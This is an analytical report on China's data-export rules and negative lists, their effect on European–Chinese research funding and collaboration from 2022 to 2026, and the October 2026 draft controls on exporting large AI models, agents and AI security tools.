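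Universities probably can't use these thresholds. The city's management rules are open to public institutions, but a note in the AI section limits that section to "enterprises" in the AI field. The section also covers only text, speech and images, not video. The same note defines training data as input samples used to train a model, so it is unclear whether conversations used only for testing are covered, even though product testing is listed as a permitted use. A university working with a company might ask the company to be the exporter, if the company actually controls the data and has the right to send it.

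### Other lists and their gaps

Shanghai's list has applied across the city since 2026. It covers 109 data items in finance, shipping, trade and commerce, and meteorology, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Q&A* (2026). The list has no general section on AI.

The meteorology section of Shanghai's negative list includes "AI datasets" built from important weather data. It excludes weather models and the datasets they generate, as well as data about weather outside China. Unlike Beijing's AI section, it also applies to public institutions. A Shanghai university could therefore share the outputs of a forecasting model more easily than the radar records used to train it.

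If Shanghai has no negative list for a field, the national thresholds still apply to exports of that field's data. Data is "outside the negative list" only if officials considered its field and left that kind of data off the list.

A CAC principle lets the cities use each other's negative lists. Shanghai has collected lists from nine other provinces and cities, covering 22 sectors, for companies to consult. It is less clear whether an AI company in Shanghai can automatically rely on Beijing's higher thresholds. Beijing requires a risk assessment and official approval for each list it borrows, so a Shanghai company would do well to ask one of Shanghai's 19 cross-border data centres first. The Guangdong Provincial Government has extended its negative-list measures to the Shenzhen part of the Hetao technology zone, which is intended for cooperation with Hong Kong.

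To use Beijing's list, an exporter must file an application with its district, even for data it believes is outside the list. The application must explain why each item needs to go abroad and give the foreign recipient's name, country, main business and head. The district has 10 working days to review the documents and then sends its opinion to the city authorities for a joint review. Under Beijing's 2026 filing guide, the resulting notice is valid for three years, and the exporter must update its filing within 15 working days if the transfers change. This process is quicker than a security assessment but not much less work than filing a contract.

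### When a dataset's class changes

The CAC argues that the notification rule makes exporters' obligations clear. If they have not been notified that their data is important and it has not been published as such, they do not need to apply for an assessment, and the safe harbour protects them if they failed to recognise important data earlier. Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy* translates the CAC's broader argument that the rules let companies move the data they need while preserving oversight of data that affects the public interest.

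This certainty applies more to past exports than to future ones. An institution that learns it holds important data must apply for an assessment within two months of the notice if it wants to keep exporting the data. A project can therefore begin lawfully without any procedure and need approval a year later, even if the data and partners are the same.

Suppose a Chinese university starts sending readings from factory robots to a German lab to study how the robots' control software fails. No published standard covers the readings at first, but eight months later a regulator issues one for manufacturing that does. The university now has to prepare a self-assessment, renegotiate its agreement to include the required terms and wait up to 57 working days, or possibly longer, for a decision. The 2024 provisions don't specify whether the German lab must delete the readings it already has.

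New lists are likely. In June 2026 three central government departments announced plans for national standards on identifying important data in manufacturing, telecoms, geographic information, cars, medicines, seeds, aerospace and civil aviation. MLex's *China to narrow data-export restrictions with granular negative lists* (2026) also reports that free-trade zones and pilot cities will be able to write more detailed lists, down to individual data fields. The planned standards do not include one for AI, although those for cars and medicines could cover driving models and medical models. The law firm Linklaters reported that the financial regulators consulted on their own guide early in 2026.

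Beijing's rules require officials to add exported data to the list promptly if they discover that it affects or may affect national security. The district then tells affected exporters to update their filings. Such changes are hard to avoid in any system that responds to new risks, but researchers lack a transition rule that lets an approved study finish under its original terms.

The more detailed standards should still help on balance, because some lists use numbers that a researcher can check. Beijing's section for drug companies, for instance, treats medical records of 100,000 people or more as important data, but sets no minimum for detailed data on HIV and sexually transmitted diseases. A company can use a smaller sample to stay below the 100,000 threshold, and can see in advance that the HIV and sexually transmitted disease data will require an assessment.

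Otherwise ordinary data can also count as important data if the collection is very large. Under Beijing's reference rules, a company's holdings are important data once they include personal information on 10 million people, or sensitive information on 1 million. Several chatbot companies would exceed these figures. It is unclear from the rules whether a sample of 2,000 conversations from such a collection is also important data. It probably isn't, because otherwise the generous thresholds for AI training data would be of little use to the largest companies.

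A joint project can reduce the damage by agreeing in advance what happens if the data's classification changes. The agreement could require the Chinese side to pause transfers, let the foreign side keep working with data it lawfully received, and divide the analysis so each team can finish part of it alone. Such terms cannot override an official order, but they avoid an argument about who broke the contract.

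### Later duties and guidance

Holding important data has become more work, even if the data never leaves China. The risk assessment measures in force since August 2026 require institutions that hold it to assess the risks every year, according to GMT8 Press (2026). After a major change that could harm the data's security, they must also promptly assess the part that changed. A university that accepts a company's important data for a safety study may have these duties for as long as it keeps a copy.

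Certification became a practical alternative to the standard contract in January 2026. Both are available for the same amounts of personal information, so certification does not help a project that has reached the threshold for an assessment. It also does not cover important data. Mok (2025), in *Legislation Roundup*, lists the certification rules and another set of CAC answers on the exemptions, dated October 2025.

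The CAC now makes many of its smaller adjustments through such answers, which it published in April, May and October 2025 and in January and July 2026. The answers are not laws or measures, and a court might give them little weight, but the officials who wrote them also decide the applications. A guide to the 2024 thresholds that omits them will be out of date in places.

### How many exports the CAC has approved

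The CAC had completed 298 security assessments by March 2025, and 44 of the applications involved important data. SESEC's *Part 2—Q&A on China's Data Export Security Management Policies* reports that it refused seven of the 44 (15.9%). So important data can leave China, and most exporters that completed the process got permission to export at least some of it.

The approval rate was lower for individual data items. The CAC approved 325 of the 509 items of important data listed in the 44 applications, or 63.9%. The seven failed applications could account for all 184 refused items only if they averaged about 26 items each, but the average across all 44 was under 12. Some successful applicants therefore probably had to leave items out. A research team could get permission to send its test results but not the records needed to interpret them.

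Approval was more common among exports in general, and the CAC said it approved more than 90% in 2024. Holly Chik of the SCMP quoted Wang Qi, a CAC official, as saying that most failures were due to missing consent from individuals. A few exporters failed because they had not shown a sufficient need to export important data, or because of security risks. A research team can arrange consent before it applies.

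The number of assessments has remained small. MLex's *China unveils important data security review pass rates in policy update* (2025) notes that the total in March 2025 was only 13 higher than at the end of 2024. That is about four a month, compared with an average of about ten a month since the system began in September 2022. The higher thresholds probably explain much of the fall, but three months is a short period to judge by, and it included the Chinese New Year holiday.

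The CAC has not separated universities from companies in these totals, which are the latest known national figures. The totals also leave out exporters that withdrew an application or never made one, so the refusals do not include a university that abandons a dataset because its lawyers cannot tell whether it is important data.

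## What happened to research collaborations from 2022 to 2026

The first data export that the CAC approved under its 2022 rules was for a joint medical study. Few other research transfers have been publicly identified, so most of the evidence about the rules' effect comes from funders, surveys and counts of joint papers. That evidence is mixed. Three European funders, including one in Sweden, stopped offering new joint grants with China's main science funder after 2021, but the number of papers that researchers in Sweden published with Chinese co-authors kept increasing up to 2024.

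### The Amsterdam–Beijing transfer

On 18 January 2023 the CAC's Beijing office announced that Beijing Friendship Hospital could send data to the University of Amsterdam's medical centre. Caixin's *Cancer Collaboration Becomes First Overseas Data Transfer Approved Under New Regime* (2023) describes a joint study of cancer treatment. According to GALA's *First cases of security assessment approval for outbound data transfers in China*, a post from a lawyers' network, the study was clinical research in colorectal medicine at several centres, so the hospital was probably sending patient records. Global Times' *China’s first case of data export security assessment for data export approved* (2023) gives neither the number of patients nor the kinds of record.

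The application went through both the Beijing office and the national CAC. The exact duration is not public, but the formal stages took at most 20 weeks, because the assessment system opened on 1 September 2022.

The hospital also had more help than most applicants could expect. The Beijing office was promoting pilot cases, and it guided 16 institutions in health care, finance, aviation and other fields through a formal application. Two of them, the hospital and Air China, had passed by the time of the announcement. By 22 February the office had received 48 formal applications, but the CAC had still approved only those two, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Many of the other 46 were probably still within the official time limits, so they had not necessarily been refused.

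The case shows that a Chinese hospital could get permission to send data to a foreign university, even under the strict original rules. It is much weaker evidence of how a small AI lab would fare if it applied without an official guiding it.

### Three funders pause and two resume

European research organisations were worried about the data laws well before this approval. In September 2021 the EU R&I Knowledge Network on China described uncertainty on both sides about current and future projects. Times Higher Education's *European institutions concerned by Chinese data protection rules* (2023) quoted a spokeswoman for the German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public research funder, as saying that German organisations with a presence in China were "quite concerned" about the new data rules. It also reported that the Max Planck Society, which runs 85 research institutes, was hiring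 a law firm to advise its researchers on the PIPL. Neither organisation described a project that the rules had stopped.

The German Research Foundation (DFG) froze all co-funding of German–Chinese projects in 2023, according to *China's data protection laws and their implications for research collaborations* (2024), a briefing from STINT, a Swedish foundation for international academic cooperation. The freeze was to last until legal experts from the two countries had worked out what researchers could do under both China's data laws and the GDPR.

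The wider pause became public in April 2025, when Reuters published *China's data protection rules prompt pause from major European research funders*. The DFG, the Swedish Research Council and the Swiss National Science Foundation told Reuters that they had offered no new co-funding with the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) since 2021. This is compatible with STINT's date if the DFG issued no joint calls for two years before it formally froze them. For their last projects with the NSFC, the DFG had provided €6.6 million, the Swiss funder 4.8 million francs and the Swedish funder 36 million kronor, or about $17 million in total.

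The funders told Reuters their reasons were access to data, possible conflicts with their own countries' data laws, and legal liability for themselves or research institutes. The Swiss funder said researchers could not tell when a collaboration might lead to penalties, because the definition of important data was unclear. The DFG thought exporting important data would be "extremely difficult (if not virtually impossible)".

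The DFG's warning looks overstated, since by March 2025 the CAC had approved most applications to export important data, at least in part. The Swiss complaint was also somewhat out of date, because the March 2024 notification rule had already removed some of the uncertainty. But funders have to commit money for three or four years, and a dataset's classification can change in that time.

A European official in talks with China's science ministry about the law told Reuters that the ministry recommended researchers sort out any issues themselves. The funders wanted an answer that would cover all their projects. The United States came closer to getting one in December 2024, when it signed a science agreement with China that promises complete and timely exchange of data from joint activities. If either side triggers the dispute mechanism, the two governments must meet within 60 days to discuss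 their data dispute. The agreement does not exempt universities from security assessments, but it gives a researcher's government a way to raise a blocked transfer.

By late 2026 the pause had partly ended.

| Funder | Last joint call before the pause | New joint calls with the NSFC |
|---|---|---|
| German Research Foundation | 2021 | July 2025, for mathematics projects |
| Swedish Research Council | April–June 2021, for projects on diagnosis and prevention | May–June 2026, for research networks on disease prevention |
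| Swiss National Science Foundation | 2021 | None announced by August 2026 |

The German funder resumed with a subject that it expected to involve no sensitive data or military uses, according to DFG's *25 Years of the Sino-German Center in Beijing* (2025). The subject, "intelligent numerical mathematics", combines machine learning with methods for solving equations by computer. The call could fund up to eight projects from July 2026 to June 2029, with up to 1.5 million yuan each in direct costs on the Chinese side, according to NYU Shanghai's *2025 NSFC-DFG Joint Research Program* (2025). An earlier joint call in 2017 drew more than 550 proposals.

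The new German grants also specify who is responsible for complying with Chinese law. The DFG expects partners to sign a cooperation agreement and requires the Chinese side to assess whether the authorities need to check the project's data. The two funders supply a template for the agreement, so teams don't have to negotiate data terms from scratch, although the law remains uncertain. Germany's research ministry offers initial legal advice. An April 2026 call from the Sino-German Center, which the two funders run together in Beijing, also required applicants to sign a form on personal data (DFG, 2026).

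Sweden has resumed funding research collaboration with China, but on a smaller scale. The Swedish Research Council's *Project grant for cross-disciplinary collaboration between China and Sweden* (2021) supported research projects. Its *Network grant for research collaboration between China and Sweden* (2026) gives the Swedish side 250,000 kronor a year for two years, mainly for workshops, meetings and travel. The grant does not cover salaries or equipment. A network may plan joint use of research data, but it would need other money to do most of the research.

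Switzerland had not announced a new call by August 2026, when an NSFC delegation visited the Swiss funder. The two sides discussed AI in basic science, among other subjects, according to NSFC's *Vice President Lu Jianhua Leads Delegation on Working Visit to Germany* (2026). Smaller Swiss grants continue. *Switzerland* (2026), a study by the Slovak institute CEIAS, describes a University of Zurich programme that offers up to 50,000 francs for small research projects with Asian partners, including Chinese ones.

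Other funders did not stop. In April 2025, the month of the Reuters report, the NSFC opened a joint programme with Britain's Royal Society and funders in Flanders, Italy and Belarus, according to NYU Shanghai's *2025 NSFC-RS, FWO, CNR, and BRFFR Joint Research Program* (2025). The programme's Chinese title refers to cooperation and exchange projects, which may involve less data than the grants the other three funders had paused. Still, the same Chinese laws applied to everyone, so the pause was the three funders' own decision about how much legal risk to accept. They did not tell Reuters of any joint project that Chinese officials had refused.

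### What researchers say about working with China

In early 2023 the German research project WIKOOP-INFRA surveyed scientists about their work with Chinese partners. Of the 388 people who completed the survey, 313 had worked with such partners. *Ergebnisse der Umfrage zu wissenschaftlichen Kooperationen mit Partnern aus China* (2024) reports that about half thought cooperation was useful for recruiting young researchers (52%) and building networks (51%). Far fewer saw much benefit in access to Chinese data, know-how or facilities.

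This could mean that data restrictions had little to disrupt in these scientists' work, or that they expected little from Chinese data because it was already hard to get. The survey results fit both explanations. More than half of the respondents worked in physics and astrophysics, which rarely need personal information, and participation was voluntary. Researchers who study chatbot users or patients might well have answered differently.

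A more recent Swedish survey covers obstacles more directly. For *Swedish research collaborations with China still increasing, but politically more difficult*, Mo Welin and Sundqvist (2025) contacted 473 researchers in Sweden who had published with someone in China between 2021 and 2024. Of the 96 who replied, 89% said their collaboration had worked well, but 57% thought political obstacles had reduced cooperation between the two countries.

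Most of the obstacles they described came from the Swedish side. One researcher said their university had banned many of their collaborations with China. Another had won a grant for joint work, but a newly hired head of security suggested stopping the project, and it never went ahead. Others reported that universities had ended all work, whatever the subject, with the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven Chinese universities with close military ties. Concerns about China were less common, but 34% thought researchers risked unjust surveillance by the Chinese authorities, and 39% thought expressing political views could harm their cooperation.

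The survey's questions were about politics, and none of the results concern data exports. The sample also leaves out anyone whose collaboration collapsed before it produced a paper, and these people are the most likely to know of a project that the data laws stopped.

STINT called the 2024 provisions "a significant easing" of the rules on sending data abroad and considered the article on academic cooperation the most important part for scientists. The higher thresholds probably helped more, since that article exempts only data that never needed an export procedure. STINT based its assessment on the text of the provisions two months after they took effect, so it does not show whether researchers sent more data abroad.

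In the same briefing, STINT wrote that the new legislation had left people outside China unable to use China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database, and warned of "potentially devastating effects" on social science research about China. The easing did not reverse this loss, which could matter more to a foreign scholar of Chinese AI policy than any rule about model weights. Times Higher Education reported that the CAC separately fined CNKI 50 million yuan in 2023 for illegally handling personal information.

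### Why health research is an imperfect guide to AI

More is known about health research than about other fields, partly because so much of it involves identifiable patients and therefore needs official approval. Thibaut calls the Chinese approach "managed openness". Regulators allow selected collaborations, especially on cancer and drug trials, but decide case by case. Successful projects typically have a strong Chinese partner, a formal ethics review and repeated contact with regulators, and some keep their computing systems in China. The Amsterdam study fits at least part of this description.

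Health researchers also face separate controls on human genetic resources, which date from 2019. In May 2026 the National Health Commission proposed new detailed rules for them. Thibaut expects the new rules to leave more low-risk studies to ethics committees but keep genomic data under tight control. A foreign hospital therefore needs more permits than a foreign AI lab, but it also has more precedents to follow.

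AI researchers can avoid exporting data more often than clinical researchers can. A cancer trial needs data from real patients, but a team testing a chatbot can write its own questions, use a public test set or have each side run the same code on its own data. The CAC's figures don't include such teams, even if they would have learned more from real conversations. The rules therefore probably cause more AI studies to be changed than refused, and the changed ones are much harder to count.

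Delays also matter more in AI than in clinical research. An 11-week wait is tolerable in a trial that follows patients for five years, but it can use up most of an AI team's time before a conference deadline. AI teams may also want to send code and weights, which raise questions about technology exports that patient records usually do not.

Foreign universities are also more nervous about AI than about most medicine. TU Chemnitz, a German university, advises general caution in AI research with Chinese partners because of possible military, economic and unethical uses. It cites a 2024 recommendation in which the Council of the EU named AI as a sensitive technology. A German professor who drops a Chinese AI partner may be following this kind of advice without ever having considered the PIPL.

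Thibaut explains that in medical AI, a provider that moves health data or an AI workflow based on it across the border must meet both the ordinary export rules and AI rules on lawful sources, consent, annotation and labelling. A joint study of whether a diagnostic model fails on certain patients would probably take longer to arrange than a normal clinical or chatbot study.

### Documented AI cases

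The clearest AI example is DAIR-V2X, a driving dataset that combines data from vehicles and roadside equipment. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) released it in February 2022 with Baidu's self-driving unit and three other organisations. The institute announced in *AIR Released DAIR-V2X, the World's First Vehicle-Infrastructure Cooperative Autonomous Driving Dataset* (2022) that users in China could download it. The project's page, *DAIR-V2X* (2022), offers unlimited downloads "within mainland China".

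The team published its paper at CVPR, a leading international computer vision conference, and released code for working with the data. Researchers abroad could read the paper and run the code, but they did not get the data on the same terms.

Data law is a plausible but unproven reason for the restriction. The Data Security Law had been in force for almost six months, and recordings of Chinese roads can reveal sensitive sites. But the restriction could also have come from mapping rules, the companies' commercial interests or the cost of hosting large files for users worldwide. The wording on the project page may also mean that people elsewhere could get limited access rather than none.

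The German–Chinese mathematics call is better evidence of joint AI work going ahead. It covers ways to train machine learning systems more efficiently and reliably, and the DFG asks for the projects' code and data to be open. The funders could support this work because they chose a topic that does not need private data. The same approach would suit some safety research, such as mathematical work on whether a model's behaviour stays stable when its inputs change slightly. It would not work for research that needs private conversations, such as a study of what Chinese teenagers ask chatbots.

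There is no publicly known case of China's data or security rules blocking a joint AI safety project, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. The field is small, a university has no reason to announce that it turned down a proposal, and researchers who still need that university's goodwill have good reason to keep quiet. The CAC's published totals don't identify individual projects, so they could include a refused safety dataset without outsiders knowing.

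### Why joint papers do not settle the question

Sweden has the most useful published figures. Mo Welin and Sundqvist counted about 5,088 papers with authors in both Sweden and China in 2024, up from 194 in 2001. Papers with authors from only those two countries, which are a better sign of close cooperation, rose from 119 to 1,663. Growth has slowed in recent years, but the numbers had not fallen by 2024, three years after the data laws took effect and three years into the Swedish funder's pause.

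The laws may still have done harm. Papers appear long after researchers collect the data, so some of those from 2024 will have used data that crossed the border before 2021. The number might also have grown faster without the laws. Mo Welin and Sundqvist suggest that formal agreements may have ended while individual researchers kept working with people they already knew. A fall in AI studies that use personal data would not be visible in a total for all subjects, because such studies are a small share of it.

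A fall in collaboration would be just as hard to interpret. Joint research between China and the United States has declined since 2018, three years before the data laws, so something else must have started the decline. The DFG blames both the pandemic and the data legislation, which came close together, for disrupting its work with China. In 2023 China widened its Counter-Espionage Law to cover data related to national security and interests, but STINT points out that the law doesn't define those interests. A researcher frightened by that law might stop sending data that the CAC would have allowed.

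Foreign security policy also changed over these years. ETH Zurich now screens applicants from countries it considers high-risk for more applied research, and CEIAS counts 22 Chinese universities on its list for extra checks. The Swiss funder cited the data law when it explained its pause to Reuters, but Swissinfo's *Swiss universities on guard against Chinese espionage* reports the pause alongside the funder's concerns about spying. Both may have contributed to the decision.

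The EU has since added its own restrictions. Its research programme for 2026 and 2027 generally bars Chinese institutions from research projects in health, civil security and digital technology, and completely excludes universities under China's industry ministry. The German government answered questions about these limits in Deutscher Bundestag's *Forschungssicherheit und wissenschaftliche Kooperationen mit China und Kohärenz mit neuen Regelungen* (2026), and said it had no central figures on the number of German–Chinese projects in sensitive fields each year since 2016. Without such figures, it is unclear whether the number of German AI projects with China fell after 2021, or what caused any decline.

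#### A study that could isolate the Chinese rules

A better study would compare joint papers that need data from inside China with joint papers that do not. Both kinds suffered from closed borders and political distrust, but the data-export rules should mainly affect the first. The study would then make the same comparison for another partner country, such as Japan, to remove changes that affected data-heavy research everywhere. Economists call this a *triple-difference* design:

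Effect = (*D*<sub>China</sub> − *N*<sub>China</sub>) − (*D*<sub>Japan</sub> − *N*<sub>Japan</sub>)

Here *D* is the percentage change, from before the Chinese rules to after them, in joint papers that need the partner country's data, and *N* is the same change for joint papers that do not. In an invented example, joint papers that need Chinese data fall by 20% while other papers with China rise by 10%, so *D* − *N* is −30 percentage points. With Japan, the two kinds rise by 5% and 10%, so the difference is −5 points. Subtracting Japan's difference from China's gives an estimated effect of the Chinese rules of −25 points. Nobody is known to have published such an estimate for AI.

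This design would overstate the amount of research lost if a team replaced Chinese chat logs with a public test set, because *D* would fall and *N* would rise. Foreign security rules that target data-heavy work with China would also distort the estimate, which is a reason to stop the count before the EU's new restrictions. The count would require reading the papers to see where their data came from, because publication databases do not record it.

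The March 2024 easing offers a second test of whether the export procedures held researchers back, because it exempted small exports of ordinary personal information from those procedures but not exports of important data. If the procedures were the obstacle, projects that needed only the exempted exports should have recovered more than projects that needed to export important data. Grant and ethics applications would show this sooner than papers.

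#### Refusals and self-restraint

Even a good estimate of lost papers would not show who stopped the work. The CAC might have refused an export, or a Chinese university might have refused without asking it. The researchers might have dropped the idea after reading about a fine, or a foreign university might have ended the project on security grounds. Each cause has a different remedy. Clearer law would help a cautious university administrator, for example, but not a Swedish researcher whose own head of security objects to the partner.

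To tell them apart, someone would need to follow proposals from the first enquiry and record who ended each one, at what stage, and which rule they cited. Chinese universities have part of this information in their approval files, and foreign research offices have another part. The stated reasons would still need checking, because the data law is a convenient excuse for rejecting a project that nobody wanted to approve anyway. Separate, anonymous interviews with both teams would probably identify some of these cases. They would also reach the researchers whom existing surveys miss, those who never got as far as a joint paper.

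## The 2026 controls on AI technology exports and researchers' travel

China controls exports of technology separately from exports of data, so a trained model may be hard to send abroad even if it contains no personal details. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed extending the technology controls to the largest AI models, capable AI agents and AI tools for finding software flaws. No final list is known to have appeared by early December, but exporters must already register some transfers of the technologies in the draft. Since September, officials have also been able to stop people who break technology trade rules from leaving the country.

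### The export catalogue before 2026

China's technology export catalogue has two parts. One lists technologies that nobody may export under any circumstances, and the other, which is much longer, lists technologies under restriction. The catalogue itself does not explain how officials review exports in the restricted part, as CSET's translators note in MOFCOM's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). (MOFCOM is the commerce ministry.)

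The State Council's regulations on technology trade, as revised in 2020, require an exporter to get a letter of intent from the commerce ministry, which can take 30 working days, before holding substantive negotiations with the foreign side and signing a contract. The licence can then take another 15 working days. Researchers usually agree on a project first, over several months, and ask about permits at the end.

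The catalogue's best-known AI entries date from August 2020, when the ministries restricted technology for personalised recommendations and for "AI interactive interfaces". ByteDance was then under American pressure to sell TikTok, and the recommendation entry appeared to cover TikTok's algorithm. The interface entry included speech recognition, microphone arrays, voice wake-up and "interactive understanding", and could arguably have covered almost any talking chatbot. Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022) describes a proposal to narrow that entry to interfaces for Chinese and minority languages.

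Neither entry mentions model weights. In 2024, a Chinese lab that wanted to send a large text model to a foreign university had no clear sign that it needed a licence, and several Chinese companies were releasing such models worldwide.

### The talks with AI companies

In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a later Reuters story, adds that Beijing had worried that American models could speed up cyberattacks. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the commerce ministry led the closed-door talks, which began in June. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

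The strictest option would have ended much joint safety testing, because a partner abroad could not have queried those models even over the internet. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that the industry had warned regulators about tighter controls, and noted that the measures might appear in the next revision of the catalogue.

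Officials were also dealing with Manus, which had developed a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, treats this case as an important reason for the new controls. That would explain why the controls focus so much on changes in technology ownership, which are rare in academic work.

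### A draft list and a duty already in force

The commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026 (商务部, 2026). It contains a draft, which is not yet binding, and a registration order that took effect the same day.

The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine. It would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November. Earlier revisions suggest the final version could take months. The ministry closed comments on its December 2022 draft in late January 2023, but the revised catalogue is dated 21 December 2023 (MOFCOM, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2023, translated by CSET). The next revision took about six months, from January to July 2025.

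The registration order fills the gap until the revised catalogue takes effect. Before exporting a technology on the draft list, an exporter must register on the commerce ministry's online platform if the export involves:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling intellectual property;
- licensing technology from China for use abroad;
- a change that makes a foreign party the owner or actual controller of technology in China;
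- any other situation in which the ministry explicitly requires registration.

On the form, the exporter gives basic details about itself and the recipient, along with the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the export. It may list several technologies on one form only if it is sending them to the same recipient at the same time. A safety team with partners in three countries would normally fill in three forms, and might have to enter a value of zero on each.

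Exports that began before 16 October but were not complete by then also need registration. A university that licensed a listed technology to a foreign lab in 2025 and is still handing it over should therefore check now whether it must register. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reported that Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics made the same point about ongoing exports. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, added that the duty goes beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect investments and corporate deals.

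Registration is less demanding than licensing. The announcement sets no waiting period and gives the ministry no explicit power to refuse a registration, although the commerce ministry said in answers to the press that one purpose of registration is to prevent "potential export risks". Exporters must decide for themselves whether they need to register, and can consult the two ministries if they have difficulty.

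The order covers everything on the draft list, including the technologies that the ministries want to prohibit. Read literally, it would let a lab register one of those technologies and export it before the final list takes effect. Few labs would want to try, because to register they must tell the government exactly what they are about to send and to whom.

### The AI entries that matter to research

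荣 gives the thresholds in detail. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account of the state broadcaster, gives the same figures for large models. The table shows the entries most likely to affect a joint AI project.

| Technology | Proposed status | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on core data and then used to provide services | Prohibited | Applies at any size |
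| Large models trained on important data and then used to provide services | Restricted | Applies at any size |
| Core technology of other large models | Restricted | At least 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten |
| AI agents | Restricted | Certain levels of planning, coordination or tool use |
| High-performing agents specially or mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Prohibited | Use and performance together |
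| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited | None reported |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted | None reported |

The list also includes chip designs, voiceprint recognition and the technology behind clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips.

#### Models trained on sensitive data

A small university model could fall below all the size limits and still need a licence because of its training data. Suppose a Beijing lab trains a modest driving model on street footage that shows military sites. If the footage is important data, the model would be restricted even with a thousandth of the parameters of a leading chatbot. To know whether it needs a licence, the lab would first have to find out how officials classify the footage, which depends on the sector and local lists described earlier.

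Neither 荣 nor 玉渊谭天 mentions a minimum share of important data in the training set. If the final list sets no minimum, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes) could need a licence even if only a few thousand of them were important data. A developer who had collected a little important data by accident might not know it was in the training set.

Both data entries describe models that are trained and then used to "provide services". A purely experimental model that never leaves the laboratory arguably provides no service, so it might fall outside both entries. That reading would help researchers, but the ministry has not publicly confirmed it.

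#### Large models

Meeting any one of the three thresholds is enough. The compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used in training, which researchers commonly estimate as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Many recent models contain far more parameters than they use at any one moment. In an invented example, a model has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, and it trains on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or a ninth of the threshold, but the draft would still restrict it because of its total size.

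Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Associated Press) that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters. 荣 adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 to the models above that size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but 荣 places it in the world's top ten, which would also be enough for the controls to cover it.

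The ranking threshold is the hardest to plan around because rankings differ between tests and change whenever a competitor releases something better. A model could be eleventh when two labs agree to study it and ninth when the Chinese lab sends the weights. The published accounts do not specify whose ranking counts or on what date. However, this threshold adjusts automatically as the field advances, whereas officials would have to amend the catalogue to raise the other two.

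Most academic experiments use much smaller models. A team that trains a 7-billion-parameter model on public text to study deception would not come close to any of these limits, unless its model unexpectedly ranked among the world's top ten. The size thresholds mainly affect foreign partners who want to study the internals of a leading Chinese company's models.

#### Agents

An agent would be restricted if it met any one of three sets of conditions:

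- it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks with 80% accuracy, and completes 90% of them;
- it can coordinate at least 60 agents at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent and reaching 85% consistency;
- it can use at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one 90% of the time and succeeding 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

A separate entry covers agents that make fast decisions in changing conditions. To be covered, a system must have a depth of 20 decision steps or at least ten agents working at once, respond within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units, and outperform 90% of people on standard game tests. Rong thinks the entry is aimed at military uses but could also cover the decision engines in game-playing systems from companies such as Tencent and NetEase.

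These figures are precise but difficult to apply without an agreed test. An agent may complete 93% of the subtasks in one set of office tasks and 70% in another. Safety researchers also often build better tools around an agent to find the most dangerous things it could do, and this might raise an agent that was below the threshold above it.

#### Malware and software flaws

The ministry says it included the malicious-code entry because such technology could be used to attack sensitive systems or get around national defences, and would be dangerous in the hands of hostile groups. Few safety researchers would disagree, but the entry is awkward for them because testing whether a model can write malware may involve getting it to do so.

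A list of requests for malware and a table of refusal rates would probably not count as technology for generating malicious code, but a model trained specifically to write malware and keep altering it to evade antivirus software very likely would. The draft prohibits exporting that technology outright, so a team could not apply for a licence to share the model, however careful its foreign partner was. The team could run the model in China and send only the measurements.

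The 2021 rules on software flaws already stop a Chinese team from telling a foreign co-author about a particular undisclosed flaw. The new entry on vulnerability discovery would also control AI tools for finding flaws, even those that have not yet found any. A study of how well AI finds flaws could therefore need a licence for the tool and still have to withhold some results.

The ministry says most of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators, which implies that some have none. If vulnerability discovery has no threshold, a student's simple script that uses a chatbot to look for bugs would fall under the same heading as a system able to attack a power grid.

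### Published technology, automatic licences and access over the internet

The proposed controls do not cover AI technology that is already in the public domain, which here means publicly available through open-source release, academic papers or similar means, even if someone holds the copyright. 荣 counts DeepSeek-V4-Pro as public because the company has posted the full weights under an open licence, and counts the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max as public as well. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so this exclusion would not cover it.

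The draft offers an *automatic licence* for technology that is not yet public. This is a simplified licence that, according to the ministry, would let exporters send the technology almost as soon as they apply. It would cover open-sourcing AI technology, joint research and development using foreign resources, and taking part in international standards work. It would also cover Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad or have their chips made there. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would receive further help with exports for training, sharing technology and writing rules together.

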